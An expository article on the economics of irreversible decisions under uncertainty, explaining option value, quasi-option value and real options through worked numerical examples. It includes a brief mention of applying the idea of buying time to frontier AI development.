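# Option value and the economics of irreversible decisions under uncertainty

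## The problem: deciding now or deciding later

The economics of irreversible decisions under uncertainty is the study of choices that are hard to reverse and whose results nobody can fully foresee, such as whether to dam a river, build a factory or license a new chemical. The decision-maker can act now or wait. Waiting delays the electricity or profit, and may forfeit it, but the decision-maker may meanwhile learn something that changes the decision. Economists study how much this chance to learn is worth and when it outweighs the losses from waiting.

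### Where the question came from

The question came out of American disputes over dams and wild land. Government economists had long judged a dam by its measurable products, chiefly power, flood control and navigation. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, took the same approach in a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein. They compared rival schemes for Hells Canyon, a gorge of the Snake River, and left the beauty of the wild river out of their calculation of economic efficiency. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) traces how Krutilla changed his mind. By 1967, in "Conservation Reconsidered", he was arguing that the loss of a unique landscape is an economic cost like any other, since its continued existence is part of the real income of the people who care about it. He also pointed out that a society can still develop a valley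 it has preserved, but cannot undo the development.

In the same year the quarrel over Hells Canyon reached the US Supreme Court. Three parties wanted to build at much the same site, and the Federal Power Commission had picked one of them. In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* the Court sent the case back, by six votes to two, and told the commission to consider whether anyone should build there at all. As Banzhaf quotes the opinion, the Court also said the commission had hardly explored whether delaying construction would serve the public better than building at once.

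Krutilla (1967), in a short piece for the magazine *Resources*, described how such losses add up. If an agency takes its decisions one by one and each time favours the use that most people want, eventually no wild places remain for the minority who prize them, because no later decision can bring back a place already gone.

Economists added what people might learn by waiting to the formal theory a few years later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in certain important cases, justify some restriction of the activity that causes them. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, credits that paper and one by Claude Henry from the same year with opening the field. Its core idea is that society may do better to postpone a decision until it knows more about the costs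 and benefits. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied the same logic to companies deciding when to invest, and economists have also applied it widely to climate policy. The question has now reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building stronger ones. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" in case capabilities outrun people's ability to understand or control them. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic later announced, on 30 November 2026, that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

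### A valley that can wait

Some basic terms come first. The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8 has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1. *Discounting* converts later sums into today's terms: at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, 110 due in a year is worth 100 now, because 100 put in the bank today would grow to 110. The *net present value* of a project is its expected benefits minus its costs, with later sums discounted to today. In symbols,

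NPV = Σ E[Bₜ − Cₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in period t, E stands for expected value, r is the discount rate per period, and the sum runs over all the periods the project lasts. The usual rule is to go ahead when the result is above zero.

Suppose a public authority owns a wild valley. It can develop the valley now, for example by building a dam, or wait and decide next period. All figures are relative to leaving the valley wild, which counts as zero. Development gains 2 this period. Next period it either gains 10 or loses 8, with equal chance. The loss occurs if the wild river turns out to be worth much more than the electricity. Nobody can undo the development, and the example leaves out discounting to keep the sums simple.

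If the authority develops now, it collects 2 this period and an expected 1 next period, so developing now is worth 3. If it waits but learns nothing, it forgoes the 2 and faces the same gamble next period. It would still develop then, since an expected 1 is better than 0, so waiting without learning is worth 1.

If the authority learns before its second choice which of the two outcomes it faces, it develops in the good case and gains 10. In the bad case it leaves the valley alone and gets 0 instead of losing 8. Waiting and learning is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

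Waiting is the better choice here, but an official who applies the usual rule will develop now because the net present value is 3, which is above zero. His arithmetic is correct, but he has compared developing now only with never developing. He has left out the plan of waiting for the news and developing only if it is good. That plan has an expected value of 5, which is 2 more than developing now.

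That margin has two parts. By waiting, the authority gives up the 2 it could have earned this period but avoids a one-in-two chance of losing 8, an expected loss of 4. If this period's gain were more than 4, the authority should develop at once, even with the prospect of news. Discounting also favours developing now, because the benefits of waiting come later. In this example, the advantage of waiting disappears at a discount rate of 100 per cent per period, which is only about 7 per cent a year if a period lasts ten years.

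The authority in the example is not averse to risk. It considers only the average payoff and would take any gamble for which that average is positive. It waits because information lets it avoid the bad outcome.

### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Three conditions together make waiting valuable in the valley: the step is hard to reverse, its consequences are uncertain, and some of the uncertainty will resolve in time to act on it. Economists have long used much the same list, which Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve trace to the papers of 1974. Dixit and Pindyck list irreversibility, uncertainty and some leeway about timing, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* reproduces their version. The table removes one condition at a time and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

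| Case | Developing now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valley as described | 3 | 5 | Wait |
| Development is free to undo | 7 | 5 | Develop |
| The authority knows next period's gain will be 1 | 3 | 1 | Develop |
| No news before the second choice | 3 | 1 | Develop |

**Reversibility.** If the authority could restore the valley at no cost, it would develop now, collect the 2, and remove the development if the news was bad. That plan is worth 2 + 5 = 7, and waiting would lose the 2 without gaining anything. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) observed in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* that if such transformations were reversible, much of the conflict between preservation and development would disappear.

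In most real cases, restoration is possible but costly or slow. Suppose restoring the valley costs an amount c, which the authority pays only in the bad case. Developing now is then worth 7 − c/2. At a cost of 4 this equals the value of waiting, and above 4 waiting is better. Once the cost reaches 8, restoration is pointless because it costs as much as the loss it prevents, and the value of developing now is back at 3. Waiting can therefore be better even when development can be undone. Slow restoration has a similar effect. If the work is free but takes so long that the authority suffers half the loss of 8 before it is finished, developing now is worth 5, no better than waiting.

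Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, judge whether a decision is reversible by whether people can repair its consequences, since no decision can literally be undone. A manufacturer who makes too much of something this month can make less next month at a negligible loss, so economists can treat his decision as reversible. If he builds too large a plant, the mistake takes longer to correct because specialised equipment is hard to sell. The money or effort he cannot recover is a *sunk cost*. This loss is serious for him, but one oversized plant hardly matters to the economy as a whole.

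The geysers of Yellowstone National Park could supply steam for power stations, but drawing off the superheated water would eventually lower the underground pressure until they stopped erupting, and no engineer could restart them. Protecting them is far easier to reverse, since Congress can repeal a law. Fisher and Krutilla also describe damage that heals very slowly. A clear-cut old forest may need centuries to go through every stage of regrowth, and some of its animals may never return.

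People can take down a dam, but the valley behind it will have changed. Sediment settles in the still water, and soaked banks may slide into the reservoir when the level drops, as happened at Brownlee Reservoir in the upper part of Hells Canyon. Different things will grow on the altered ground. Whether this counts as restoration depends partly on who is judging. A family looking for a campsite may be content with the result. Fisher and Krutilla suggest that for people who value the place because it was never disturbed, the restored valley is like a good copy of an old master, and better restoration techniques will not help much. The cost of undoing a step, c in the example, therefore includes whatever the repair fails to bring back, which is the hardest part to quantify.

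**Uncertainty.** Suppose next that the authority knows next period's gain will be exactly 1, the old average. It has nothing to learn by waiting, so it develops now. The same reasoning applies to other certain figures. If it knows it will gain 10, it develops now for a total of 12, and if it knows it will lose 8, it never develops. It might still have reasons to postpone a project under certainty, such as an upcoming fall in building costs, but it could fix the date today.

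Irreversibility can matter even without this uncertainty, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Fisher and colleagues worked out the best path of development for an area whose benefits change over time in a way the planner can foresee. They found that the planner should build less than current benefits and costs would justify if she would soon want to undo some of the development. For example, suppose building in the valley brings a certain gain of 2 now and a certain loss of 8 later. An official who considers only the present period would build and later regret it.

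For Hells Canyon, they expected the benefits of a dam to shrink as technical progress made other sources of power cheaper, and the benefits of the wild canyon to grow with population, incomes and the taste for wilderness. The dam should therefore be built immediately or not at all. According to Banzhaf, their simulations showed that a preservation value of between $52,000 and $147,000 in the base year would be enough to make the dam not worth building, a fraction of the best estimates of the canyon's recreation value. This was a strong argument for preserving the canyon, but not for delaying the decision, because the calculation did not depend on anything the planners expected to learn later.

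Uncertainty also has to be large enough to affect the choice. If next period's result were either a gain of 2 or nothing, the average would still be 1, but no news could make the authority regret having built, so learning would be worthless. If the result were either a gain of 4 or a loss of 2, news would have some value because the authority could avoid the loss, but waiting would be worth only 2, compared with 3 for developing now. A case for delay therefore has to identify which finding would change the decision and how much harm the change would avert.

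**Learning in time.** If no news comes, as in the last row of the table, the authority knows no more next period than it did before and has given up 2 by waiting. News that comes after the second choice is no better than none. Often the authority can't be sure that news will come at all. If the chance of learning before the second choice is q, waiting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which exceeds 3, the value of developing now, only when q is above one half. An authority that thinks it probably won't learn in time should therefore develop now, even though the step is irreversible and the possible loss is four times this period's gain.

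The authority must also still have the choice when the news arrives, which is the leeway Dixit and Pindyck have in mind. If the permit lapses at the end of this period, building is worth 3 and not building is worth 0, so the authority builds.

Mäler sets aside cases in which people invest in searching for information, while noting that human activity can affect what people find out. The valley example is simplified in a similar way, since the news comes with time, whatever the authority does.

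## Quasi-option value: what learning is worth if nature is preserved

In the valley example, waiting was better than building because new information could arrive before the second choice. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that information *quasi-option value*. Economists were already using "option value" for a different concept, the amount people will pay to avoid risk.

### The older option value

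The American economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the older idea of option value in 1964 with the example of a privately owned park that has unique trees, such as giant sequoias. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts the example and the long argument that followed. If the owner charges each visitor the most they would pay and still can't cover the park's costs, the owner closes it. Weisbrod objected that some people who may never visit would pay to keep the chance of visiting. The owner can't collect that money at the gate, so closing an unprofitable park may still make society worse off. Weisbrod thought this mattered most for things that people use rarely and unpredictably, and that are expensive to restart after a closure.

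Other economists asked whether he had found anything new. One critic held that option value was the same as *consumer's surplus*, the difference between what a visit is worth to someone and what that person pays for it. Another economist compared option value to an insurance premium. In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman defined it as the most a person would pay now for guaranteed access, minus the surplus that person can expect from it. They concluded that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes risk and is unsure of wanting to visit. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that it can be positive, negative or zero even for such a person.

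An example shows how both signs can occur. A woman has an income of 100 and an even chance of wanting to visit the park next year. If she wants to go, the visit will be worth 64 to her, so her expected surplus is 32. Her well-being is the square root of her income, a common way to represent risk aversion, since each extra unit of income adds less well-being than the one before.

Suppose missing the park would hurt her as much as a fall in income from 100 to 36, and a visit would only prevent that loss. Guaranteed access is then like fire insurance. She would pay up to 36 for it, so option value is 4. Now suppose a visit would be as good as a rise in income from 100 to 164, and missing it would leave her no worse off. Access is then more like a lottery ticket, because she pays either way and gains only if she turns out to want the trip. She would pay only about 29, so option value is about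 −3.

Cicchetti and Freeman had in effect assumed the insurance case. Henry pointed out in 1974 that their result depended on how they compared well-being across the two situations, and Reiling and Anderson agree. They add that a dam's output may have an option value too, which would count against preservation. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that the cost of bearing a risk is close to zero when a government spreads it over very many people, so a public authority may have little reason to include this premium.

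Quasi-option value does not depend on anyone's dislike of risk. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher derived it for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result and may learn over time.

### The two-period model

Arrow and Fisher described their result as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Henry, working separately, called his the irreversibility effect. Graham-Tomasi (1985) summarises it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*: the expected net benefits of development are lower when the planner takes uncertainty and learning into account than they are under certainty. Michael Hanemann later put the argument into clearer notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out in full in *Option Value*.

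An authority chooses what share of a tract of wild land to develop now, d₁, and what further share to develop next period, d₂. Neither share can be negative, because nobody can undo development, and together they cannot exceed 1. The authority knows this period's benefits, B₁(d₁). Next period's benefits, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depend on the total share developed and on an unknown θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows only there. Benefits in both periods include the value of the land left wild.

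The model makes two simplifying assumptions. First, benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the best share to develop is always 0 or 1. Second, what the authority learns about θ does not depend on d₁. Fisher and Hanemann defend the second assumption by pointing out that people discover a plant's medical value by studying it, not by clearing its habitat.

Suppose the authority preserves the land this period and expects no news. It then has to choose next period's action on averages alone:

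V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If it will know θ before it chooses, it can pick the better action in each case, and the average comes afterwards:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

If it develops everything now, news is of no use to it, and the value is the same either way:

V̂(1) = V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Quasi-option value is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of preserving without it:

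QOV = V̂(0) − V∗(0).

In the valley, V∗(0) is 1 and V̂(0) is 5, so the quasi-option value is 5 − 1 = 4. Both terms assume that the authority leaves the valley alone this period. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) therefore describes quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on preservation. This condition distinguishes it from the real option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for investments.

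### Why it cannot be negative

Once the authority knows θ, it can still follow any plan it could have fixed in advance, such as developing next period whatever happens, or it can switch to a better one. It therefore does at least as well for every value of θ, and so also on average. In symbols, E[max{X, Y}] ≥ max{E[X], E[Y]}, which is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal when the same choice is best for every value of θ.

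In the all-or-nothing model, quasi-option value is always the smaller of the expected gain from development in the good cases and the expected loss in the bad ones. In the valley, these are 5 and 4, so quasi-option value is 4. The authority would develop next period even without news, so news helps only by sparing it the expected loss. If the odds had been bad enough, the authority would have planned to leave the valley alone, and the benefit of news would have been the chance to gain 10. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) contains the same rule in financial terms, with quasi-option value equal to the lesser of the values of a call and a put, the options to buy and to sell at a fixed price.

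News is therefore worth most when the later decision is close. If the chance of the good outcome rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.8, and so does the quasi-option value. The authority could still lose 8, but the news is unlikely to change its decision to develop.

Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value might be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which can be negative. Suppose developing the valley gains 6 this period instead of 2. Developing now is then worth 7 and waiting for news is worth 5, so preserving has a net benefit of −2. The quasi-option value is still 4, but this is less than the 6 gained by developing this period. Arrow and Fisher had written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

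Fisher and Hanemann also describe quasi-option value as a notional tax on development. In the original valley, an official who ignores the prospect of news values developing now at 3 and waiting at 1, so he builds. If his superiors charge him 4 for building, developing now is worth −1 to him, so he waits. His figures then put waiting ahead by 2, which is its true advantage.

### The value of information in the whole problem

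An authority deciding whether to pay for a study needs to know the *value of information* rather than the quasi-option value. The value of information is how much the expected value of the best plan rises when information will arrive before a later choice. In the valley, waiting for the information is worth 5 and developing now is worth 3, so the value of information is 5 − 3 = 2, half the quasi-option value.

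The gap depends on how much the authority gives up by preserving. In the table, only this period's gain from development changes.

| Gain from developing this period | Developing now | Waiting without news | Waiting with news | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

When the gain is −1, the authority preserves the valley this period whether or not it expects news, and the two measures are equal. When the gain is 6, it develops now in either case and never uses the news, so the news is worth nothing to it. Quasi-option value is still 4 because it measures what the news would be worth if the authority had preserved the valley.

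The value of information never exceeds the quasi-option value, V̂(0) − V∗(0). If the best plan with news is to develop now, the value of information is zero. If the best plan with news is to wait, the value of information is V̂(0) minus the value of the best plan without news. That plan is worth at least V∗(0), since preserving is one of the choices, so the difference is at most V̂(0) − V∗(0).

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information. His proof with Fisher shows he means that option value is at least as large as the value of information. The 2015 finance paper calls this a mistake, but its uninformed investor must act now or never, while Hanemann's uninformed planner may also postpone. Suppose developing the valley this period costs 3. Building now is worth −2, so someone who must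 act now or never gets 0, and the freedom to wait for news appears to be worth 5. But a planner who expects no news can still get 1 by building next period. Information adds only 4 to that, which equals the quasi-option value, so Hanemann's bound holds.

The distinction matters when information costs money. Fisher and Hanemann note in their reply to Freeman that research is not worth buying if it costs more than the value of information. In the original valley, a study that costs 3 is not worth buying, even though the quasi-option value is 4. Waiting and paying for the study would leave the authority with 2, while developing at once would give it 3.

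### Developing part of the valley

So far the authority has developed everything or nothing, because every hectare was worth the same. If some sites are better than others, the best plan may be to develop only part of the valley. Hanemann warns that some of his conclusions need to change in that case.

Suppose a valley has 60 hectares, numbered from the best building site to the worst. In every period after development, hectare d yields a net benefit of 12 − d/5 if the wild river turns out to be worth little, or −d/5 if it turns out to be worth a lot. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected net benefit is 6 − d/5. An authority that expects to learn nothing more about the river's value develops 30 hectares, the point where this expected benefit reaches zero.

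An authority that expects news must also consider what it will want next period. In the good case it will want to develop all 60 hectares, so starting early does no harm. In the bad case it will want none, but the land already developed will keep losing money, with a loss of d/5 on the last hectare. The bad case has a probability of one half, so the expected loss is d/10. The authority stops developing where this period's average gain on the last hectare equals that expected loss: 6 − d/5 = d/10. This gives 20 hectares, a third of the valley instead of half.

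With a tax of 2 per hectare, an official who ignores the news would also stop at 20 hectares. In the all-or-nothing valley, the tax that corrected the official's decision equalled the value of learning given preservation. Here the total tax is 40, while the value of learning if the whole valley stays wild this period is 90 and the value of information in the whole problem is 60.

In a 1985 paper, Graham-Tomasi proved for a general form of this problem that expecting perfect information never leads an authority with a single best level of development to develop more in the first period, and leads it to develop less if the news might make it regret what it has built. He reported that Hanemann saw the gap between the tax and the value of learning as a sign that the concept is not well defined. Graham-Tomasi thought both measures useful and proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax". By 1993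 he had decided that "quasi-option value" should mean the tax, so readers of an applied study need to check which of the two it reports. He also noted that the tax can be negative under more general assumptions, so the prospect of better information may call for more development now.

### An estimate for a wild relative of corn

Few economists had tried to estimate quasi-option value when Graham-Tomasi reviewed the field in 1993. Fisher and Hanemann made one attempt, using the example of a wild relative of corn that a search party found high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The grass is immune to several major corn viruses and grows back every year, so breeders hoped to develop a perennial corn from it. If someone had already planted the area with a modern hybrid, breeders would have lost this possibility.

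Fisher and Hanemann used simplified demand and supply equations for US corn from earlier research. With existing seed, their supply curve starts at a price of about $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that in the best case a new variety would lower this to $1.25, bringing American consumers and producers a combined gain of $6.82 billion a year. They gave preservation a 25 per cent chance of bringing any such benefit. They assumed that developing the tract would bring a benefit of at most $7 billion, with a 90 per cent chance that it would be positive.

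On these assumptions, the expected later benefit is $0.763 billion if the tract stays wild and $3.111 billion if it is developed. In some cases, though, the new corn would turn out to be worth more than the development, and a planner who had kept the land wild could then choose the corn. An official who compares only the averages would miss this possibility, which Fisher and Hanemann value at $0.328 billion, about a tenth of the expected later benefit of development. They conclude that nobody should develop the tract now unless this period's benefits from development exceed those from preservation by more than that amount.

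The authors call the example partly hypothetical and admit to "cheating", because the plant had already been discovered. They suggest reading the figure as an estimate for 1976, the year before that. The figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. With everything else unchanged, lowering this chance from 25 to 10 per cent reduces the option value to about $0.15 billion, and raising it to 50 per cent increases the option value to about $0.62 billion. The benefits go to American farmers and consumers, while the land is in Mexico. A Mexican landowner would have no reason to give up $0.328 billion for their benefit unless someone paid him.

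Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking the planner directly what she would pay to learn about future benefits before her later choice, assuming that she does not develop now. The question must include this assumption, because in the original valley she should answer 4 with it but only 2 if she is free to develop at once. Her answer may also depend on whether she is asked what she would pay for the information or what compensation she would want for going without it. The two amounts agree if she regards money as a perfect substitute for information.

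### Using the number in practice

To calculate quasi-option value, an analyst has to specify what people may learn, when they will learn it and how reliable the information will be.

The reliability of the information can alone determine whether the authority should wait or develop now. Suppose a study of the original valley is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever outcome is true. After a favourable report, developing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. After an unfavourable one, the expected value is −4.4, so the authority leaves the valley alone. Favourable reports come half the time, which makes waiting worth 3.2, barely more than the 3 from developing now. If the study is right only 70 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 2.3 and the authority should develop at once. If it is right no more than 55 per cent of the time, the authority would develop even after an unfavourable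 report, so the quasi-option value is zero.

These calculations take the study as given. Graham-Tomasi points out in his 1993 review that how much people learn depends on how much they spend on research, and that a fuller model would let the decision-maker choose that spending too. Learning can also depend on development itself. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, which weakens the case for preserving the site until more is known.

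Analysts can also count the same benefit twice. Freeman had argued that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed. An analyst who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average leaves out the value of learning and needs to add quasi-option value, but one who has already valued the plan of waiting for news has included it. For the original valley, that plan is worth 5, and adding the quasi-option value would raise it to 9. If developing this period gained 6, building now would be worth 7, which is more than 5, but an analyst who used 9 would wrongly advise the authority to wait.

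She can also make the opposite mistake and undervalue preservation, by adding the 4 to the value of never developing, which is 0. Suppose developing this period gains 3.5, which makes building now worth 4.5. She would value preservation at only 4 and tell the authority to build, although waiting for the news is worth 5.

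## Real options: when a firm should commit its money

Companies face much the same problem as the valley authority when they consider building a factory or drilling an oil well. They cannot recover most of the money they spend, they do not know future prices, and they can often postpone the decision. The finance scholar Stewart Myers named such investment opportunities *real options* in 1977 because they resemble options on shares.

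### The right to invest as a call option

A *call option* gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder of an American option can use this right at any time before it expires. Suppose the fixed price is 100, the share trades at 110 and the option sells for 14. If she buys the share now, she gains 10 but gives up an option worth 14. Traders call the 10 the option's *intrinsic value* and the remaining 4 its *time value*. The time value exists because she profits if the share climbs further and can refuse to buy if it drops below 100. But she receives no dividends until she owns the share, which can be a reason to buy early.

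A firm with an investment opportunity is in a similar position to the holder of a share option. The value of the finished project corresponds to the share price, and the sunk cost of building it corresponds to the fixed price at which the holder can buy the share. While the firm waits, it misses the profits the project would have paid, just as the option holder misses dividends. When it invests, it gives up the chance to see how the market develops before deciding, and it should count the value of that chance as one of the project's costs.

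Dixit and Pindyck's book gives the example of a factory that makes one widget per period forever. It costs 1,600 to build, and the interest rate is 10 per cent per period. A widget sells for 200 now. Next period the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The expected price from then on is 200, so building now has a net present value of 200 + 200/0.1 − 1,600 = 600. A firm that waits will build only if the price rises to 300, which makes the factory worth 300 + 300/0.1 = 3,300. Waiting gives the firm an even chance of gaining 1,700 next period, which is worth ½ × 1,700/1.1, or about 773, today.

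The difference of 173 is the *real option value*, which is how much more an investment is worth when the firm can postpone it than when the choice is now or never. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* equates it with the time value of an American call.

### The trigger value

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after one period. In real markets it continues, so a firm needs a rule for when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986) derived one in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* for a project whose benefits and cost both fluctuate. Dixit and Pindyck's book also covers a simpler version in which the sunk cost I is fixed and only the project's value V fluctuates.

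V follows a random walk in proportional terms, changing in each short interval by a random percentage unrelated to earlier changes. The volatility σ measures the typical size of these changes over a year. If σ is 20 per cent, V ends the year within roughly 20 per cent of its expected level about two times in three. The payout rate δ is the share of its value that a finished project would pay its owner each year. Suppose for simplicity that investors ask for no extra return for bearing the project's risk. Payouts and growth must then add up to the interest rate r, so V grows by r − δ a year on average.

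The firm can wait indefinitely and plans to invest when V first reaches some level V\*. To find the best V\*, it first needs today's value of a dollar paid when V reaches V\*. This value depends only on the ratio of V to V\*, because V's movements are proportional to its level. V must pass 150 on its way from 100 to 200, so the discount factor for the whole climb is the product of the factors for the two parts. A power of the ratio has both properties, so the dollar is worth (V/V\*)ᵇ today, for some number b.

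The promise of that dollar is an asset, and like any other it must earn the interest rate on average. An asset whose value is proportional to Vᵇ grows at an average rate of (r − δ)b + ½σ²b(b − 1). The first term comes from the average growth of V. The second comes from its fluctuations, since for b above 1 a rise in V adds more to Vᵇ than an equal fall takes away. Setting the sum equal to r gives a quadratic equation for b:

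½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

If the payout rate is positive, one root is above 1 and the other is negative. The firm uses the root above 1, because the negative root would make the dollar worth more the further V fell below V\*.

The plan of investing at V\* brings a profit of V\* − I when V gets there, so today it is worth (V\* − I)(V/V\*)ᵇ. A higher V\* means a larger profit, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may never get it. The plan is worth most where the derivative with respect to V\* is zero, which is where V\* = b(V\* − I). Rearranging gives the *trigger value*, the project value at which it becomes best to invest at once instead of waiting:

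V\* = I × b/(b − 1).

Under the usual net present value rule, the firm invests as soon as V exceeds I. The trigger is always higher than I, because b/(b − 1) is greater than 1. When the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent, the quadratic simplifies to b(b − 1) = 0.08/σ².

| Yearly volatility | b | Trigger as a multiple of cost, V\*/I | Chance that a project worth I today ever reaches it |
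|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 70% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 27% |

The last column follows because V has no average growth when the two rates are equal, so its chance of ever reaching V\* is V/V\*. In simulations of their model, McDonald and Siegel found that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Suppose a project costs 100 and its value, V, has a volatility of 20 per cent. When V is 100, the project's net present value is zero, but the right to invest is worth (200 − 100) × (100/200)² = 25. When V is 150, the firm could gain 50 by investing, but the right to invest is worth 56.25, so it should wait. At 200 the two are equal, and the firm should invest. An approximate trigger is good enough. When V is 100, the opportunity is worth 25 if the firm plans to invest at 200 and 22 if it plans to invest at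 150. If it follows the usual rule and invests at 100, its net gain is zero.

The trigger also depends on what the firm loses by waiting. At 20 per cent volatility, raising the payout rate from 4 to 8 per cent lowers the trigger from 2.00 to 1.39 times the cost. If the project pays out nothing, b falls to 1 and there is no trigger, because the firm can always do better by waiting a little longer.

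The trigger can be high even when the firm has nothing to learn by waiting. Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent, the payout rate is 2 per cent, and the firm knows exactly how V will grow. It should still wait until V is twice the cost, I. Until then, the interest it saves each year by postponing the payment, 4 per cent of I, is more than the payouts it misses, 2 per cent of V.

### Why only bad news favours waiting

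In a 1983 paper on irreversible investment and business cycles, Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, described what he called the *bad news principle*. When a firm can wait, the severity of possible bad outcomes affects whether it should invest now or later, but the size of possible good ones does not. The valley example shows why.

| Good outcome | Bad outcome | Developing now | Waiting for news | Advantage of waiting |
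|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | −8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | −12 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | −12 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

If the good outcome occurs, the authority ends up with a developed valley under either plan, so doubling the gain from 10 to 20 adds 5 to the value of each plan and leaves the advantage of waiting at 2. The bad outcome hurts only an authority that has already built, so worsening it from −8 to −12 raises the advantage to 4. In the last row, both outcomes are more extreme than in the original valley but have the same average. The advantage is again 4, and the whole increase comes from the bad outcome.

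The principle also holds in the widget example, where the firm discounts later profits. If the higher price is 400 instead of 300, waiting is still better by 173. If the lower price is 50 instead of 100, waiting is better by 423. Greater volatility makes both large gains and large losses more likely, but the firm holds back because of the losses. The chance that a new product could sell far better than anyone expects is a reason to invest at some point, but not before the news arrives.

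This conclusion holds only if waiting does not reduce the good outcome. Suppose the valley authority would lose a quarter of it by waiting. With a good outcome of 10, waiting is worth 3.75, which is still 0.75 more than developing now. With a good outcome of 20, waiting is worth 7.5, which is 0.5 less than developing now. A firm that waits can lose part of the good outcome in this way if a rival enters the market first.

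### Options that a firm gains by investing

Investing uses up an option, but it may also give the firm a new one. Andrew Abel, Avinash Dixit, Janice Eberly and Robert Pindyck analysed this in 1996 for a firm that installs some capital now and can adjust the amount later. If the firm can resell its equipment, buying it also provides a *put option*, the right to sell at a fixed price, which makes investing now more attractive. The option to buy more equipment later makes investing now less attractive, because the firm can delay part of its purchase until it knows more. Greater uncertainty makes both options more valuable, so it may either raise or lower investment today.

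In the widget example, a factory is worth only 1,100 to the firm if the widget price falls to 100. If the firm could then sell the factory for 1,480, building now would be as good as waiting, and at any higher resale price it should build now. The firm would have to recover more than 92 per cent of the 1,600 it spent on the factory. That would be hard, because other companies would also see little profit in a factory when widgets sell for 100. Selling or closing part of a plant limits losses in the same way, though by less.

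According to *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, reversible investment is the only case for which economists have suggested that the usual net present value rule gets the timing right under uncertainty.

An opportunity to expand favours investing now if the firm can get it only by investing now. Suppose building the widget factory now would secure the site next door, where the firm could build a second factory next period if the price rises. The right to build there is worth 773, which raises the value of building now from 600 to 1,373, compared with 773 for waiting. If the firm could get the second site whether or not it built now, the site would add 773 to both plans and the firm should still wait. A first project may also be worth starting for the information it yields.

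### Are the two option values the same?

Real option value and quasi-option value both concern waiting under uncertainty, and economists have disagreed about whether they are the same. Hanemann noted in 1989 that quasi-option value, the Arrow–Fisher–Henry concept, differs from the option value in Bernanke's paper. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, nevertheless argued that quasi-option value is equivalent to the option value Dixit and Pindyck use. If he was right, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options.

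Fisher reasoned that being able to postpone is valuable only because people learn while they wait, and that information is valuable only because they can postpone. To prove the equivalence, he subtracted the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with it, then cancelled the terms they had in common. This left the formula for quasi-option value, V̂(0) − V∗(0). But the cancellation is valid only if waiting is the best plan both with and without learning. In the valley it isn't, because an authority that expects no news develops now. The values of the best plans with and without learning differ there by 2, while the quasi-option value is 4. Fisher also let the planner who expects no news develop the land next period, whereas Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with a now-or-never choice.

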